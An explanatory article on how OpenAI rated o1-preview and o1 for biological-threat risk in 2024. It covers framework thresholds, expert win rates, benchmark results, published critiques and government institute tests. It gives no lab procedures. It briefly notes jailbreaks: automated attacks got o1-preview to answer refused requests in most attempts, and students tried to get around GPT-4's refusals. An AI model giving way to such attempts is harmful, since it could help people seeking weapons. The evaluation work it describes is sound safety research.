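# OpenAI's finding that biology experts preferred o1-preview's biorisk answers to expert-written ones

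## What was OpenAI testing for, and what does "medium" risk mean?

In a safety report of 12 September, OpenAI (2024), the company that makes ChatGPT, reported that biologists with PhDs usually preferred its model o1-preview's answers about creating biological threats to those written by human experts. They judged the model's answer more accurate in 72% of comparisons. In December, OpenAI (2024) reported a similar result for its next model, o1. OpenAI rated both models a "medium" risk, which meant that in its view they could help experts reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one.

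Both reports are system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe the safety tests they ran and the results. The September card first covers routine checks, such as whether the model refuses requests for criminal advice and how often it makes up facts, and then tests for catastrophic misuse, including the biology comparison. OpenAI still publishes these reports. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in biology, has separate parts on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards.

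o1-preview was the early version of o1. OpenAI trained both with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, so that they would reason through a problem at length (in a "chain of thought") before answering. They are old models now. Microsoft lists o1-preview among the models it has retired from its Azure cloud service, and OpenAI plans to shut down even the later o3 on 11 December 2026. By November 2026 Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, was working through the biology tests of a model several generations on. The percentages from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current systems. How OpenAI obtained them, and what it concluded from them, is still worth understanding.

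### The 2024 Preparedness Framework

The word "medium" comes from the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI's policy for rating models on catastrophic risks. OpenAI issued it on 18 December 2023 and applied it to both o1 models. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It rated each model at one of four levels in each category. The levels for CBRN were as follows:

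| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Provide information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Little changes, since those resources already exist |
| Medium | Give "meaningfully improved assistance" to existing experts in advanced CBRN-related fields, so that they are better able to create a known threat | Experts may learn critical things faster, but they already know a great deal, so the added risk is limited |
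| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or give "meaningfully improved assistance" that lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat | Many more people could create a threat, which calls for drastic action |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or let anyone at all create a known one, or carry out the whole process without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment | Attacks could cause millions of deaths, or happen on an unprecedented scale |

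For known threats, the difference between medium and high risk depends more on who receives the help than on what kind of help it is. A model reaches high if it enables someone with "basic training" to create such a threat, and OpenAI's example of that training was an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI's examples of medium-level help included tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and seldom write down. A model could therefore pass some of that know-how to a trained virologist and stay at medium, as long as a student who had taken only the introductory course could not use it to create a known threat.

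OpenAI gave no figure for how much help counts as "meaningful". It called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them, and the policy's sample scorecard had "X%" where results would go. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the company now treats 80% on one test of biorisk knowledge as an indicative threshold for high capability. The 2024 policy had no numerical threshold like this, so OpenAI relied on judgement to rate o1-preview.

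That judgement fell to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel with expertise from across the company. Under OpenAI's policy, a Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to the group, which assessed the strength of the evidence. The group's chair then sent the case and proposed next steps to OpenAI's leadership, which made the final decision, though the board of directors could reverse it. Leadership also appointed the group's members and could make decisions without the group. OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit the evaluations, at intervals set by the group or when leadership or the board asked. The group still exists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes it as a reviewer of safety determinations, under a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

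OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the model scored medium or below after mitigation, and to continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Mitigation includes safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting access to trusted users. A high score before mitigation, unlike a medium one, would have required OpenAI to withhold the model until safeguards lowered its rating to medium, and to tighten security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without those safeguards.

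OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group gave o1-preview the same rating with its safeguards as without them, "to err on the side of caution". If the group had found a high risk and applied the same caution, OpenAI could not have released the model. More probably, OpenAI would have had to argue before launch that refusals or restricted access reduced the risk. It did not have to make that argument because it claimed that o1-preview could not help novices.

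The rule no longer applies because OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, so a "medium" from 2024 should be read only against the 2024 definitions. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Another rewrite was under way by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI placed a model at the critical level for cybersecurity and prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on 30 October with a high rating for biological and chemical risk, and Infobae reported that OpenAI offers it only to organisations it approves.

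### Uplift, and three ways to test a model

OpenAI defined the lower CBRN levels by what is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model and the internet than with the internet alone. Suppose a student uses the internet to plan a laboratory procedure, and an examiner gives the plan 5 out of 10. If the student would have scored 7 with the model as well, the uplift is two points. If the score would still have been 5, the uplift is zero, however well the model answers biology questions. Researchers can't observe the same attempt both with and without the model, so they split a group of people at random, give the model to one half, and compare the average scores.

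OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of the older model GPT-4, made this comparison a design principle. Earlier work had already shown that people could get models to share information related to biological threats, but there was very little data on whether models made that information easier to obtain than the internet did.

Developers draw on three kinds of test here, and their results are easy to confuse:

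- In a **model-alone test**, researchers put questions to the model and grade its answers. OpenAI did this with o1-preview on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- In an **expert comparison**, a judge sees the model's answer next to an expert's and picks the better one. The 72% figure comes from a test like this.
- In an **uplift study**, some people do a task with the model and others do it without, and researchers compare the results.

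Only an uplift study measures uplift directly. In an expert comparison, people read the answers but don't have to use them. A specialist may rate an answer highly even if a beginner couldn't follow it, or if it contains little that an hour of searching wouldn't find. The comparison can also understate uplift, because a model that does poorly on its own may still be useful to someone who rewords the question, spots the mistakes and asks again. This is why OpenAI insisted on human participants for its GPT-4 study.

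OpenAI did come close to an uplift study of o1-preview. Six biologists spent a week answering the long questions with access to the model, and OpenAI reported that all six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offers. But this result was their opinion, gathered in a survey. OpenAI published no scores for their answers or for a group working without the model.

This matters for the rating because OpenAI had uplift studies in mind when it wrote the thresholds. The sample scorecard in OpenAI's policy includes two hypothetical uplift studies as evidence for a low CBRN rating, one with post-PhD biologists and one with undergraduates. In each, some participants have a search engine and others have a search engine plus GPT, and the model makes no difference to their success. The biologists correspond to the experts in the medium threshold, and the undergraduates to the people with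 basic training in the high threshold.

### Why OpenAI tested a version without safeguards

The answers that the biologists preferred came from what OpenAI calls a pre-mitigation model, a research version of o1-preview without the additional safety training that went into the version released to ChatGPT users.

One reason to test such a version is that a released model declines many questions about biological threats, which leaves judges with no answer to compare. OpenAI withheld the overall win rates of its post-mitigation models because they consistently refused at certain stages. Another reason is that refusals can fail. People write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and when outside testers used automated methods to turn refused requests into answered ones, o1-preview resisted only 44% of the time. Someone could also steal a model and try to strip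 out its safety training, so under the 2024 policy the pre-mitigation rating guided how hard OpenAI would work to secure it.

For all these purposes, a developer wants to test something near the worst case, and OpenAI's policy called for tests on the "worst known case", including versions specially trained for the misuse being tested. As a result, pre-mitigation results overstate what an ordinary user could have obtained from o1-preview in the autumn of 2024.

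### The GPT-4 study of January 2024

OpenAI had run a proper uplift study before o1-preview existed. It published the results on 31 January 2024 and described the study as the largest human evaluation to date of AI's effect on biorisk information.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, devised five written research tasks for everyone to attempt, one for each stage from the initial idea for a weapon to its release. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that no participant would learn how to make any one weapon. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which ones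 had involved GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how hard they found the tasks.

GPT-4 helped a little. Experts with access to it scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. GPT-4 showed no sign of saving time or making people more inventive. OpenAI suspected that completeness rose partly because models write long, detailed answers, whereas people do not always record everything they find.

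None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. OpenAI had compared the groups on many measures and tasks. It said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without the correction. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could reliably detect only very large effects. OpenAI also doubted that the usual standards for significance suit this kind of work, because they are designed to prevent false alarms, and missing a real danger does more harm than raising a false alarm. The results are best read as hints of uplift from a study too small to settle the matter.

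It also could not settle the difference between experts and students, which is what separates medium risk from high. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, and some of them spent much of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. So the experts' larger gain may reflect their unrestricted model, and the students' small gain is weak evidence about what a novice could do with one.

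The participants only wrote answers and did not carry out any procedures. OpenAI stressed that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. It had found more dangerous material online than it expected, yet bioterrorism is rare, so it thought that laboratory access and expertise in fields such as virology were more likely to be the bottlenecks.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". It also admitted that it did not know how large an uplift would count as dangerous, and asked for more research on where to set the threshold. When the Safety Advisory Group rated o1-preview that September, the policy it applied still had no figure for "meaningfully improved assistance".

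## How was the comparison run, and what did it find?

In the GPT-4 study, participants wrote answers and specialists graded them. For o1-preview, OpenAI had biologists compare pairs of existing answers, one from a model and one from an expert. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so 50% would mean that evaluators chose the model and the expert equally often.

### The questions, the evaluators and the pairs

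The questions came from the long-form biorisk set that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. The set covers the same five stages as the GPT-4 study: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI did not make it entirely clear which stages the comparison included. It once described the comparison as a test on questions about carrying out laboratory work, which ought to exclude ideation, but elsewhere reported win rates "aggregated across stages" without naming the stages.

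For each pair, the evaluator made three judgements:

- **Accuracy:** which answer addresses the question more accurately?
- **Understanding:** which answer is easier to understand?
- **Ease of execution:** which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory?

In September, 44 evaluators made 5,575 comparisons covering five model versions. These were GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low for biological threats a month earlier, and o1-preview and o1-mini, each tested with and without safety training. OpenAI did not publish win rates for the two versions with safety training, so the total includes comparisons that have no published result.

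OpenAI also reformatted the expert answers "to control for stylistic differences". Otherwise, evaluators might have recognised a chatbot's headings and bullet points and based their votes on those. OpenAI did not describe what it changed or say whether evaluators knew which answer came from the model, although the graders in the GPT-4 study had worked blind.

### The win rates

The first three rows below are from September and the last is from December. All four models are pre-mitigation versions.

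| Model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 | 75% | 69% | 80% |

o1-preview won clearly on all three criteria, though it still lost more than a quarter of the comparisons on accuracy. GPT-4o was about level with the experts on accuracy. OpenAI called GPT-4o "competitive" with the experts on every criterion, even though 61.2% for understanding is well above half, and it did not say how high a win rate must be before a model counts as better.

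Evaluators found o1-mini's answers no easier to understand than the experts', yet they judged its procedures easier to carry out almost 80% of the time. Perhaps o1-mini spelled out more steps, which would make its answers heavier reading but leave less for the reader to work out. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without seeing the answers. This difference does suggest that evaluators judged the three criteria separately instead of picking the same favourite on each.

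The December result adds less than it seems to. OpenAI reported that 46 evaluators made "thousands" of comparisons, this time across seven versions, and concluded that o1 performed similarly to o1-preview. It reused the expert answers from September, and did not say whether the evaluators included September's 44 or whether the total included the earlier comparisons. If so, the two system cards largely describe the same experiment with a model added.

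### Where the expert answers came from

OpenAI reused expert answers from its earlier evaluations of GPT-4o instead of commissioning new ones. For each comparison, it drew one at random from the three best-scoring answers by experts who had used the internet. It presumably kept three for each question, since both answers in a pair had to address the same question. The win rates depend heavily on how good these baseline answers were.

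OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) only briefly describes how the expert-written answers were produced. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Gryphon Scientific helped write the scoring rubrics. OpenAI did not report the number of participants or questions, a time limit, or what counted as a pass. It showed the pass rates only in a chart. Experts with only the internet appear from the chart to have passed roughly 30% to 50% of the time, but the text has no figures to check this against.

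If OpenAI ran the later evaluations in a similar way, its GPT-4 study from January gives some idea of what the expert-written answers are like. In that study, about 25 experts worked with only the internet in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and OpenAI reported that each task took people 20 to 30 minutes on average. On every task except ideation, very few participants in any group scored 9 or 10 out of 10 for accuracy.

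If the group was about that size, the three best answers to a question were the top eighth. That baseline is stronger than what a typical expert with a search engine would write, so o1-preview would probably have won more often against an average answer.

The baseline is weak by another standard. An expert who spends half an hour on an unfamiliar question, with no colleagues to ask and no second draft, will not produce their best work. They may also leave out things they found, as people did in the January study. Stein-Perlman (2024), in a commentary also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, found it "puzzling that novices score similarly to experts" in the evaluations that supplied these answers. If novices could nearly match the experts, expertise added little, and the answers mostly reflect what a careful person can find online and write down.

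o1-preview usually beat the best short pieces of internet research by a group of biologists. OpenAI did not compare it with specialists writing about procedures they carry out themselves, which would be a much harder test.

### How precise is 72.4%?

OpenAI published no margins of error for the win rates. The calculations here are not OpenAI's, and they assume that it divided the 5,575 comparisons evenly among the five versions, which gives each version 1,115. If every comparison were independent of the others, like separate tosses of a coin, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

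1.96 × √(0.724 × 0.276 ÷ 1,115) ≈ 0.026

That is 2.6 percentage points either way, so the win rate for accuracy would lie between about 70% and 75%. (If OpenAI counted the judgements on accuracy, understanding and ease as separate comparisons, each win rate would rest on only about 370 of them, and the margin would start at 4.5 points.)

The comparisons were not independent, because the same 44 people made all of them. On average, each evaluator would have judged the pre-mitigation o1-preview about 25 times. Someone who likes thorough answers may vote for the model nearly every time, so their later votes add less information than their first. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin of error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of judgements per evaluator and ρ measures how alike one evaluator's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different evaluators) to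 1 (identical). OpenAI published nothing from which to estimate ρ. If it were 0.1, the margin would grow from 2.6 points to 4.9.

Repeated questions could matter much more, because if o1-preview happens to be good at one question, it will win most of the comparisons on that question, however many evaluators judge it. OpenAI did not say how many questions it used. The GPT-4 study had one task for each stage, and in the September card OpenAI wrote of "the four physical success biothreat information questions" and then listed four stages, so it may again have used one question per stage. The table shows the possible effect, using 0.1 for ρ wherever judgements share a group.

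| Assumption about o1-preview's 1,115 comparisons | Margin around 72.4% |
|---|---|
| All independent | ± 2.6 points |
| 44 evaluators, about 25 comparisons each | ± 4.9 points |
| 50 questions, about 22 comparisons each | ± 4.6 points |
| 5 questions, 223 comparisons each | ± 12.6 points |

With five questions, the 1,115 comparisons would carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. A margin of error based on 48 comparisons would still be too narrow, because it ignores the evaluators' habits and because the multiplier of 1.96 is too small for so few groups. These wider margins apply to estimates of how o1-preview would do on other questions of the same kind. If the estimate covers only the questions OpenAI asked, repeating them adds no error.

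A small question set would cause another problem, because evaluators would probably have begun to recognise the expert answers, however carefully OpenAI had reformatted them. With five questions and three expert answers to each, all 5,575 comparisons would have drawn on just 15 expert answers. The average evaluator made about 127 comparisons and would have seen each of those answers roughly eight times.

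The preference for o1-preview is still unlikely to be due to sampling error, since even the widest margin of error in the table leaves its win rate above 50%. o1-preview's five-point lead over o1-mini on accuracy could be noise, as could o1's lead of less than three points over o1-preview. The 21-point gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o is less likely to be noise. Both models were compared with the same pool of expert answers and, as far as the card shows, by the same group of evaluators, so any weakness in the expert answers would have helped them both.

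### What the evaluators were judging

A win counts as one vote whether the evaluator thought the model's answer was slightly better or far better. An answer can also win when both answers contain a mistake that would ruin the procedure, so the 72.4% win rate is not the share of o1-preview's answers that were accurate.

Under the rubric for OpenAI's GPT-4 study, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps, because an early failure would prevent success later. OpenAI did not say whether it gave the evaluators in the o1-preview comparison a similar rule. Without one, an evaluator might prefer an answer that gets most steps right but makes a mistake that would cause the whole process to fail.

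The scores for ease of execution need the most caution. OpenAI titled its chart "Ease of Successful Execution in Wet Lab", but the evaluators read the procedures without trying them, and only a laboratory trial would show how easy they are to carry out. A procedure can look easy because it leaves out the part where people usually fail, and experienced biologists may fill such a gap without noticing.

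Elsewhere in the September card, OpenAI reported that its red teamers, outside experts who look for risks in a model before release, had found o1-preview more convincing than GPT-4o in certain domains because its answers were more detailed. OpenAI warned that this could lead people to trust and rely on its made-up facts. In OpenAI's own tests, o1-preview made things up less often than GPT-4o (44% against 61% on a set of short factual questions). But OpenAI had heard anecdotally that it did so more often, and the tests did not cover fields such as chemistry. The six biologists who used o1-preview for a week found that it often invented citations. An evaluator comparing two answers could easily give credit for a precise-looking reference that does not exist, and OpenAI did not say whether evaluators could look things up.

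Length may have influenced the votes too. In the January study, OpenAI found that the unrestricted research version of GPT-4 wrote differently from the standard one. In one example, it listed 18 items to the standard version's 10 and gave more statistics and sources, some of them invented. The pre-mitigation o1 models served the same purpose as that research version, so their answers may also have looked unusually thorough.

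The preference could still be right, because an answer that includes more of the necessary steps is better and usually longer. But it is hard to tell useful detail from padding, and reformatting an expert's answer does not add the details the expert left out. OpenAI could have looked at the win rate among pairs of similar length, but it published no such breakdown.

### What OpenAI did not publish

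OpenAI withheld the tasks and rubrics from the GPT-4 study because they could spread dangerous knowledge, and the same reasoning applies to the questions and answers in the o1-preview comparison, which it also didn't publish. OpenAI also left out the number of questions, the number of comparisons for each version, how often evaluators agreed with one another, and the win rates by stage, though that reasoning does not obviously apply to these figures.

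The 72.4% figure could reflect very different levels of agreement among the evaluators. They might all have preferred the model's answers on the same 72% or so of questions and the expert's on the rest, which would mean o1-preview has weak spots that someone could identify. Or they might have split about 72 to 28 on every question, which would mean biologists disagree about what a good answer looks like. Comparing several evaluators' votes on the same pair of answers would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

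The average could also obscure a poor result on one stage. A model that won 80% of comparisons on four stages and 42% on the fifth would average 72.4% if the stages counted equally. Someone trying to create a threat has to get through every stage, so the weakest result could matter more than the average. OpenAI did chart results by stage for a separate test that graded the models' answers against a rubric. Both o1-preview and o1-mini did poorly on ideation in that test.

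## How did OpenAI reach a medium rating, and did its tests support it?

OpenAI concluded in September that o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", which met its threshold for medium risk. It considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but thought the capability might be an early sign of what later models would do. It also concluded that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace. OpenAI repeated these conclusions almost word for word for o1 in December.

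To justify a medium rating, OpenAI therefore had to show that the models helped experts, which would rule out a low rating, and that they did not give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which would rule out a high one.

The rating was up from GPT-4o's low. In December, OpenAI listed the safeguards it had strengthened as its models improved, focusing mostly on CBRN and persuasion, the two categories that had risen to medium. It had filtered sensitive CBRN material out of the training data and written new refusal policies. It also used classifiers to warn users or block unsafe requests, suspended people who misused its models, and invested more in security. OpenAI called these measures preliminary and said it wanted to be prepared before any model reached a high rating.

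The Preparedness team used "indicators" to translate test results into possible risk levels, and the Safety Advisory Group looked more closely whenever a result met or approached an indicator's threshold. OpenAI published the models' scores on its biology tests but not the thresholds, so readers can't tell which scores would have changed the rating.

### Did the models help experts?

The expert comparison is not enough to answer this, because none of its experts worked with a model's help. The test that came closest was what OpenAI called expert probing, in which six biologists spent a week with o1-preview. OpenAI listed its purpose as finding out how well experts do with and without the model, but reported only the survey answers.

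All six biologists said that o1-preview sped up their search. Two said it was significantly helpful for information they would not have found online, and two said it helped organise results and explain technical protocols in plainer language. They also found it consistently accurate on topics they already knew, and useful for adapting protocols to new conditions. It struggled with the details of very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions.

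Faster work is a real benefit, but nobody appears to have timed these biologists, and OpenAI found no time saving when it timed people in the GPT-4 study. The two reports of hard-to-find information are more interesting, but they are still guesses about what those two people would have found without the model. OpenAI repeated the exercise with o1 in December and got the same counts, six out of six for speed and two out of six for new information. It did not say whether the same six people took part.

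OpenAI also had the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview grade the models' answers to the long-form questions, and reported that o1-preview did well on the four practical stages, often far better than GPT-4o. OpenAI checked the grades against those of "a trusted biosecurity expert" and adjusted the rubric and the grader in response, but did not publish how often the two agreed. A model may grade answers that resemble its own too highly, which could have inflated o1-preview's lead. The expert comparison avoids this problem because human biologists did the judging, and o1-preview still beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on accuracy.

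In the December card, OpenAI also reported an evaluation by biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a firm that does national security work. The experts devised 34 scenarios to test whether o1 could help create novel chemical or biological threats. Using OpenAI's risk levels, they rated 22 scenarios medium, 12 low and none high. They found that o1 could summarise the published literature effectively but added little beyond existing resources for designing something new and feasible.

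None of this evidence measures uplift, but it suggests that the models helped experts, and OpenAI lost little by assuming they did. The evidence is limited but sufficient to support a rating of "at least medium."

### Did the September tests rule out a high rating?

The case against a high rating matters more, because only a high rating would have held up the release. OpenAI did not report testing o1-preview with novices. It argued that creating a threat takes laboratory skills. When it released the model, it was still developing a hands-on evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and in the meantime it used written tests of laboratory knowledge as an early indicator.

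Luca Righetti examined those tests in a critique the following month. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had funded the benchmark behind two of them, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, and whether o1-preview clearly failed it. OpenAI needed both to be true, because a model that fails an easier task presumably can't do the harder one. Passing an easy test doesn't show whether a model can help a novice, and neither does failing a test that is harder than the real task or has little to do with it.

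**ProtocolQA** has 108 multiple-choice questions about finding what is wrong with a laboratory protocol. Righetti thought it was probably easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been good evidence for OpenAI's medium rating. But the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview scored 74.5%, against 57.4% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI noted that the final release version reached 81%. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, but Righetti found in the original benchmark paper that experts who could search the internet scored about 79%. With 108 questions, the usual margin of error on 81% is about seven points either way, so the result is best read as o1-preview matching the experts.

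**The tacit knowledge test** is a multiple-choice set that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific. Some answers are meant to be known only to people who have tried the protocol, and others require knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors. The pre-mitigation o1-preview scored 69.1%. OpenAI said that it "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, which scored 66.7%, but the safety-trained o1-preview also scored 66.7%. Righetti's main complaint was that OpenAI gave no expert score. Published tests of this kind often contain faulty questions, so outsiders couldn't rule out that 69% was already as good as an expert's score.

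**Cloning Scenarios** has 33 multiple-choice questions about multi-step work with DNA. It was the only one of the three tests on which o1-preview clearly scored below the experts, with 39.4% against about 60%. Random guessing would get about 20%. Because the sample is small, the margin of error on o1-preview's score is about 17 points. Righetti also doubted that passing the test was easier than helping a novice. The research organisation FutureHouse built the test to find out whether models could assist professional biologists, and the human experts needed specialised software and 10 to 60 minutes for each question. Some threats might not require this kind of work.

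Righetti also pointed out that o1-preview had to answer each cloning question without that software and without a person to break the problem into parts. He had good reason to think such a person could matter. From the charts in OpenAI's cards, he estimated that novices using GPT-4o had raised their scores on long-form biology questions from 20–30% to 50–70%, while GPT-4o alone later scored close to zero. The two results may not be comparable, because OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring in between. If they are, a model's score on its own can badly understate what a novice could do with it.

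OpenAI also had some evidence of its models' limits. It gave models a computer and asked them to do tasks that a laboratory assistant might do, such as ordering DNA, and they mostly failed. The safety-trained o1-preview looked up a published genetic sequence every time, but the pre-mitigation version never did, which suggests that the set-up mattered as much as biological knowledge. Failing to do these tasks unaided is also weak evidence of how well a model can advise a person who does them. More relevant evidence came from external scientists, who tried o1-preview on ordinary scientific tasks. They found that it left out important safety warnings and sometimes recommended unsuitable ways of containing chemicals, so a beginner who trusted it could come to harm. But these were scattered observations from a red-teaming exercise, and OpenAI gave no error rate.

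Righetti concluded that he could not tell from these tests whether o1-preview was high risk, and that he did not know whether OpenAI could either. That seems right. The statement that models cannot replace laboratory skills may have been true, but in September it was mostly an assumption.

### What the December tests added

The December card partly answers him. OpenAI published expert scores for the tacit knowledge test and added harder tests in which the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one.

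On the tacit knowledge test, every model beat the median expert's score of 57%, but none beat the experts' "consensus" score of 80%, which presumably counts the answer that most of them chose for each question. Falling short of the consensus score does not help OpenAI's case much. OpenAI's system card for the later models o3 and o4-mini gives the 80th-percentile expert's score as 63% (OpenAI, 2025). If the questions had not changed, o1-preview had outscored about four in five experts on a test designed to be obscure to people without hands-on experience. So had GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated low. Either the models had picked up a surprising amount of tacit knowledge, or people and models can answer the questions without it. The second explanation is easy to believe because the questions are multiple-choice, and a model can often eliminate the wrong options.

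The written tests support OpenAI's medium rating better. OpenAI made the 108 ProtocolQA questions open-ended and recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to set a new baseline. It reported that all of its models scored below both the median expert (42%) and the consensus (57%). o1-preview had matched experts on the same questions when they were multiple choice. On BioLP-Bench, a published test with a similar format, o1-preview scored 36% and o1 33–34%, just below the average expert's 38.4%. The benchmark's author has said he used graduate students as his experts because funds were limited, so a more experienced group might have scored higher.

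Another new test suggests the opposite. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 350 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, some with images. The safety-trained o1 scored 59%, 18 points more than GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no human score in its text, but in the April card it reported an average human baseline of 40%.

| Test | Format | Model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
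| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | o1-preview: 81% | Experts: about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | o1-preview: 69% | Median expert: 57%; consensus: 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | o1: 59% | Average: 40% |
| Cloning Scenarios | Multiple choice | o1-preview: 39% | Experts: about 60% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Written answer | All models: below 42% | Median expert: 42%; consensus: 57% |
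| BioLP-Bench | Written answer | o1-preview: 36% | Average expert: 38.4% |

Except on Cloning Scenarios, the models matched or beat a typical expert on multiple-choice questions and fell short when they had to write the answer. The written format is closer to real use, because a novice whose experiment has failed doesn't have a list of possible causes to choose from. But these are narrow failures by Righetti's standard, and a model that troubleshoots nearly as well as an average expert could still be a great help to someone who has never done it. OpenAI also wrote 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had run into in their careers. All the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points, but OpenAI gave no expert score for this test.

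### Which version of o1 did OpenAI test?

The December results had another problem. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had run many of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during training, rather than on the o1 it released. He had noticed that o1 often appeared to do worse than o1-preview, which did not match people's experience of using it.

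He quoted an OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon". Roon wrote that the company had run its preparedness tests "on an earlier checkpoint that does not follow instructions as well", and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Roon said he was not sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. When asked why OpenAI did not rerun the tests, he answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards. He added that the tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do.

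Mowshowitz thought this made matters worse, and he had a point, because testing a weaker version of a model can't show that the released version lacks a capability. OpenAI had described the tested model as "near-final" and warned that scores might vary, but it did not say that the released one was noticeably better. It also called its results a lower bound on the risk, and Mowshowitz replied that judging a model safe requires an upper bound. He sent OpenAI his draft and received no substantive reply in the two days before he published. He still said he would be surprised if o1 were high risk.

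His objection weakens the December evidence that o1 fell below a high rating. It does not affect the finding that biologists preferred o1-preview's answers, because OpenAI had already collected those comparisons in September, using a different model. The September tests had a smaller version of the same problem, since OpenAI ran most of them on a near-final o1-preview. But OpenAI disclosed this and reported the final model's ProtocolQA score, which was about eight points higher than the near-final version's.

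### The US and UK institutes' test of o1

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also tested o1 before its release. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, cybersecurity and software development, but its biology results all come from the US institute because the UK institute chose not to publish its own.

The US institute used five sets of questions from LAB-Bench, the benchmark that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. o1 scored below human experts on four of them and about the same as the experts on the fifth, which involves reading tables in research papers. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary for general readers, describes o1 as broadly comparable to the best earlier models the institutes tested, including o1-preview.

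This gives OpenAI weaker support than it first appears to, even though o1 fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA, because the two organisations scored the models differently. OpenAI's chart counted the most common of 32 answers to each question, which tends to remove occasional slips. When the US institute took the most common of 20 answers on Cloning Scenarios and let o1 use software for handling DNA sequences, o1 matched the human experts. Cloning Scenarios was the one September test that o1-preview had clearly failed. Righetti had suggested that a better set-up might close the gap, and within three months of o1-preview's release it had done so for o1, the next model.

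The institute also rewrote some multiple-choice questions about DNA sequences as open-ended ones, and o1 generally did worse on them, much as the models had on OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379.

US AISI and UK AISI had limited time to test an early version of o1, which had trouble using tools, and they warned against taking the results as a sign that any model was safe to release. The US institute said that without laboratory studies of uplift, it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk. OpenAI had no such studies of o1 either, but it stated as a finding that the model did not enable non-experts.

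### What became of the medium rating

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, promising in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The revision removed the medium level, which OpenAI had given o1-preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and would decide only whether a model had reached high or critical.

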